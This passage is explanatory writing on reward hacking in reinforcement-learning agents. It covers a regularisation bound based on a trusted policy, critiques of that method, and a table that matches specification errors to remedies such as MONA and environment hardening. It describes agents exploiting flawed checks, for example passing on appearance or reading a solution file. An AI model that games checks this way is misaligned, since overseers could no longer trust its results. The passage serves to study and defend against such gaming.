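When the correlation is 0.6 and the agent averages 1 on the proxy, the guaranteed improvement depends on χ², which measures how far the agent has strayed from the trusted policy. If χ² is 1.5, the guaranteed improvement is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.71, or about 0.03, so the agent is at least slightly better than the trusted policy. If χ² is 5, the bound falls to −1.0, so the agent could be much worse than the trusted policy despite having the same proxy score.

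In five environments, this method had better worst-case results than ORPO, which is partly to be expected because it trains for the worst case. Liu and colleagues also report higher and steadier average rewards over a wide range of correlations, which is stronger support for the method. The guarantee fails if the agent does anything the trusted policy never does, because the evidence places no limit on how bad that behaviour could be.

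Farquhar and colleagues object that distance from a trusted policy is not directly related to danger. In hide-and-seek, climbing a ramp and surfing on a box were both far from what the early seekers did, so a penalty strong enough to prevent surfing might have prevented climbing too. They add that the right strength is hard to choose when nobody can detect the exploit. The method also requires a trusted policy that behaves well. The robot in the drawer task sometimes opened the wrong drawer even before this training, so staying close to that policy could not have eliminated the mistake.

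### Which method for which error

A designer who knows where an error enters can choose a method that targets that point. Three of the remedies in the table address problems from the earlier cases: potential-based shaping for loops, varied training for wrong goals, and side-effect penalties or prohibitions for unstated limits.

| Error | Suitable method | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The check accepts an appearance, as with the Oracle | Check the true state and how it came about | Access to the game's records |
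| A bonus pays for repetition, as with healing in Pokémon | Potential-based shaping | A correct base reward |
| The world allows a way around the task, as with a readable solution file | Hardening | Somebody finding the opening |
| The reward omits something new, as with lava | Inverse reward design | Candidate rewards that include the intended one |
| The agent learned the wrong goal, as in CoinRun | Varied training or minimax regret | Levels that separate the goals |
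| The agent attempts an impossible use, as when it digs with a key | Affordance filter | Accurate estimates of what works |
| Several objects fit the instruction, as with two keys | A clarifying question | An agent that notices the ambiguity |
| The instruction omits a limit, as with the windows | Side-effect penalties or prohibitions | A measure or rule that covers the damage |
| A long exploit that nobody can recognise | MONA | An overseer who can judge single steps |
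| A proxy that fails in unfamiliar situations | Regularisation | A trusted policy that is good enough |

The search for the Tea fits none of these rows well. An affordance filter can reject "use the Tea" when the agent has none, but it can't reject "look for the Tea", which is always possible. The agent needs evidence about which version of the game it is playing and a rule for when to stop searching.

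The order of these methods also matters. MONA and regularisation make an agent less likely to find a flaw in the check, but they do not remove the flaw, so a later agent with fewer restrictions may find it. It therefore makes sense to search for exploits first, using unrestricted agents in an isolated copy of the game, then repair the check and harden the environment, and only then train the restricted agent that people will use.
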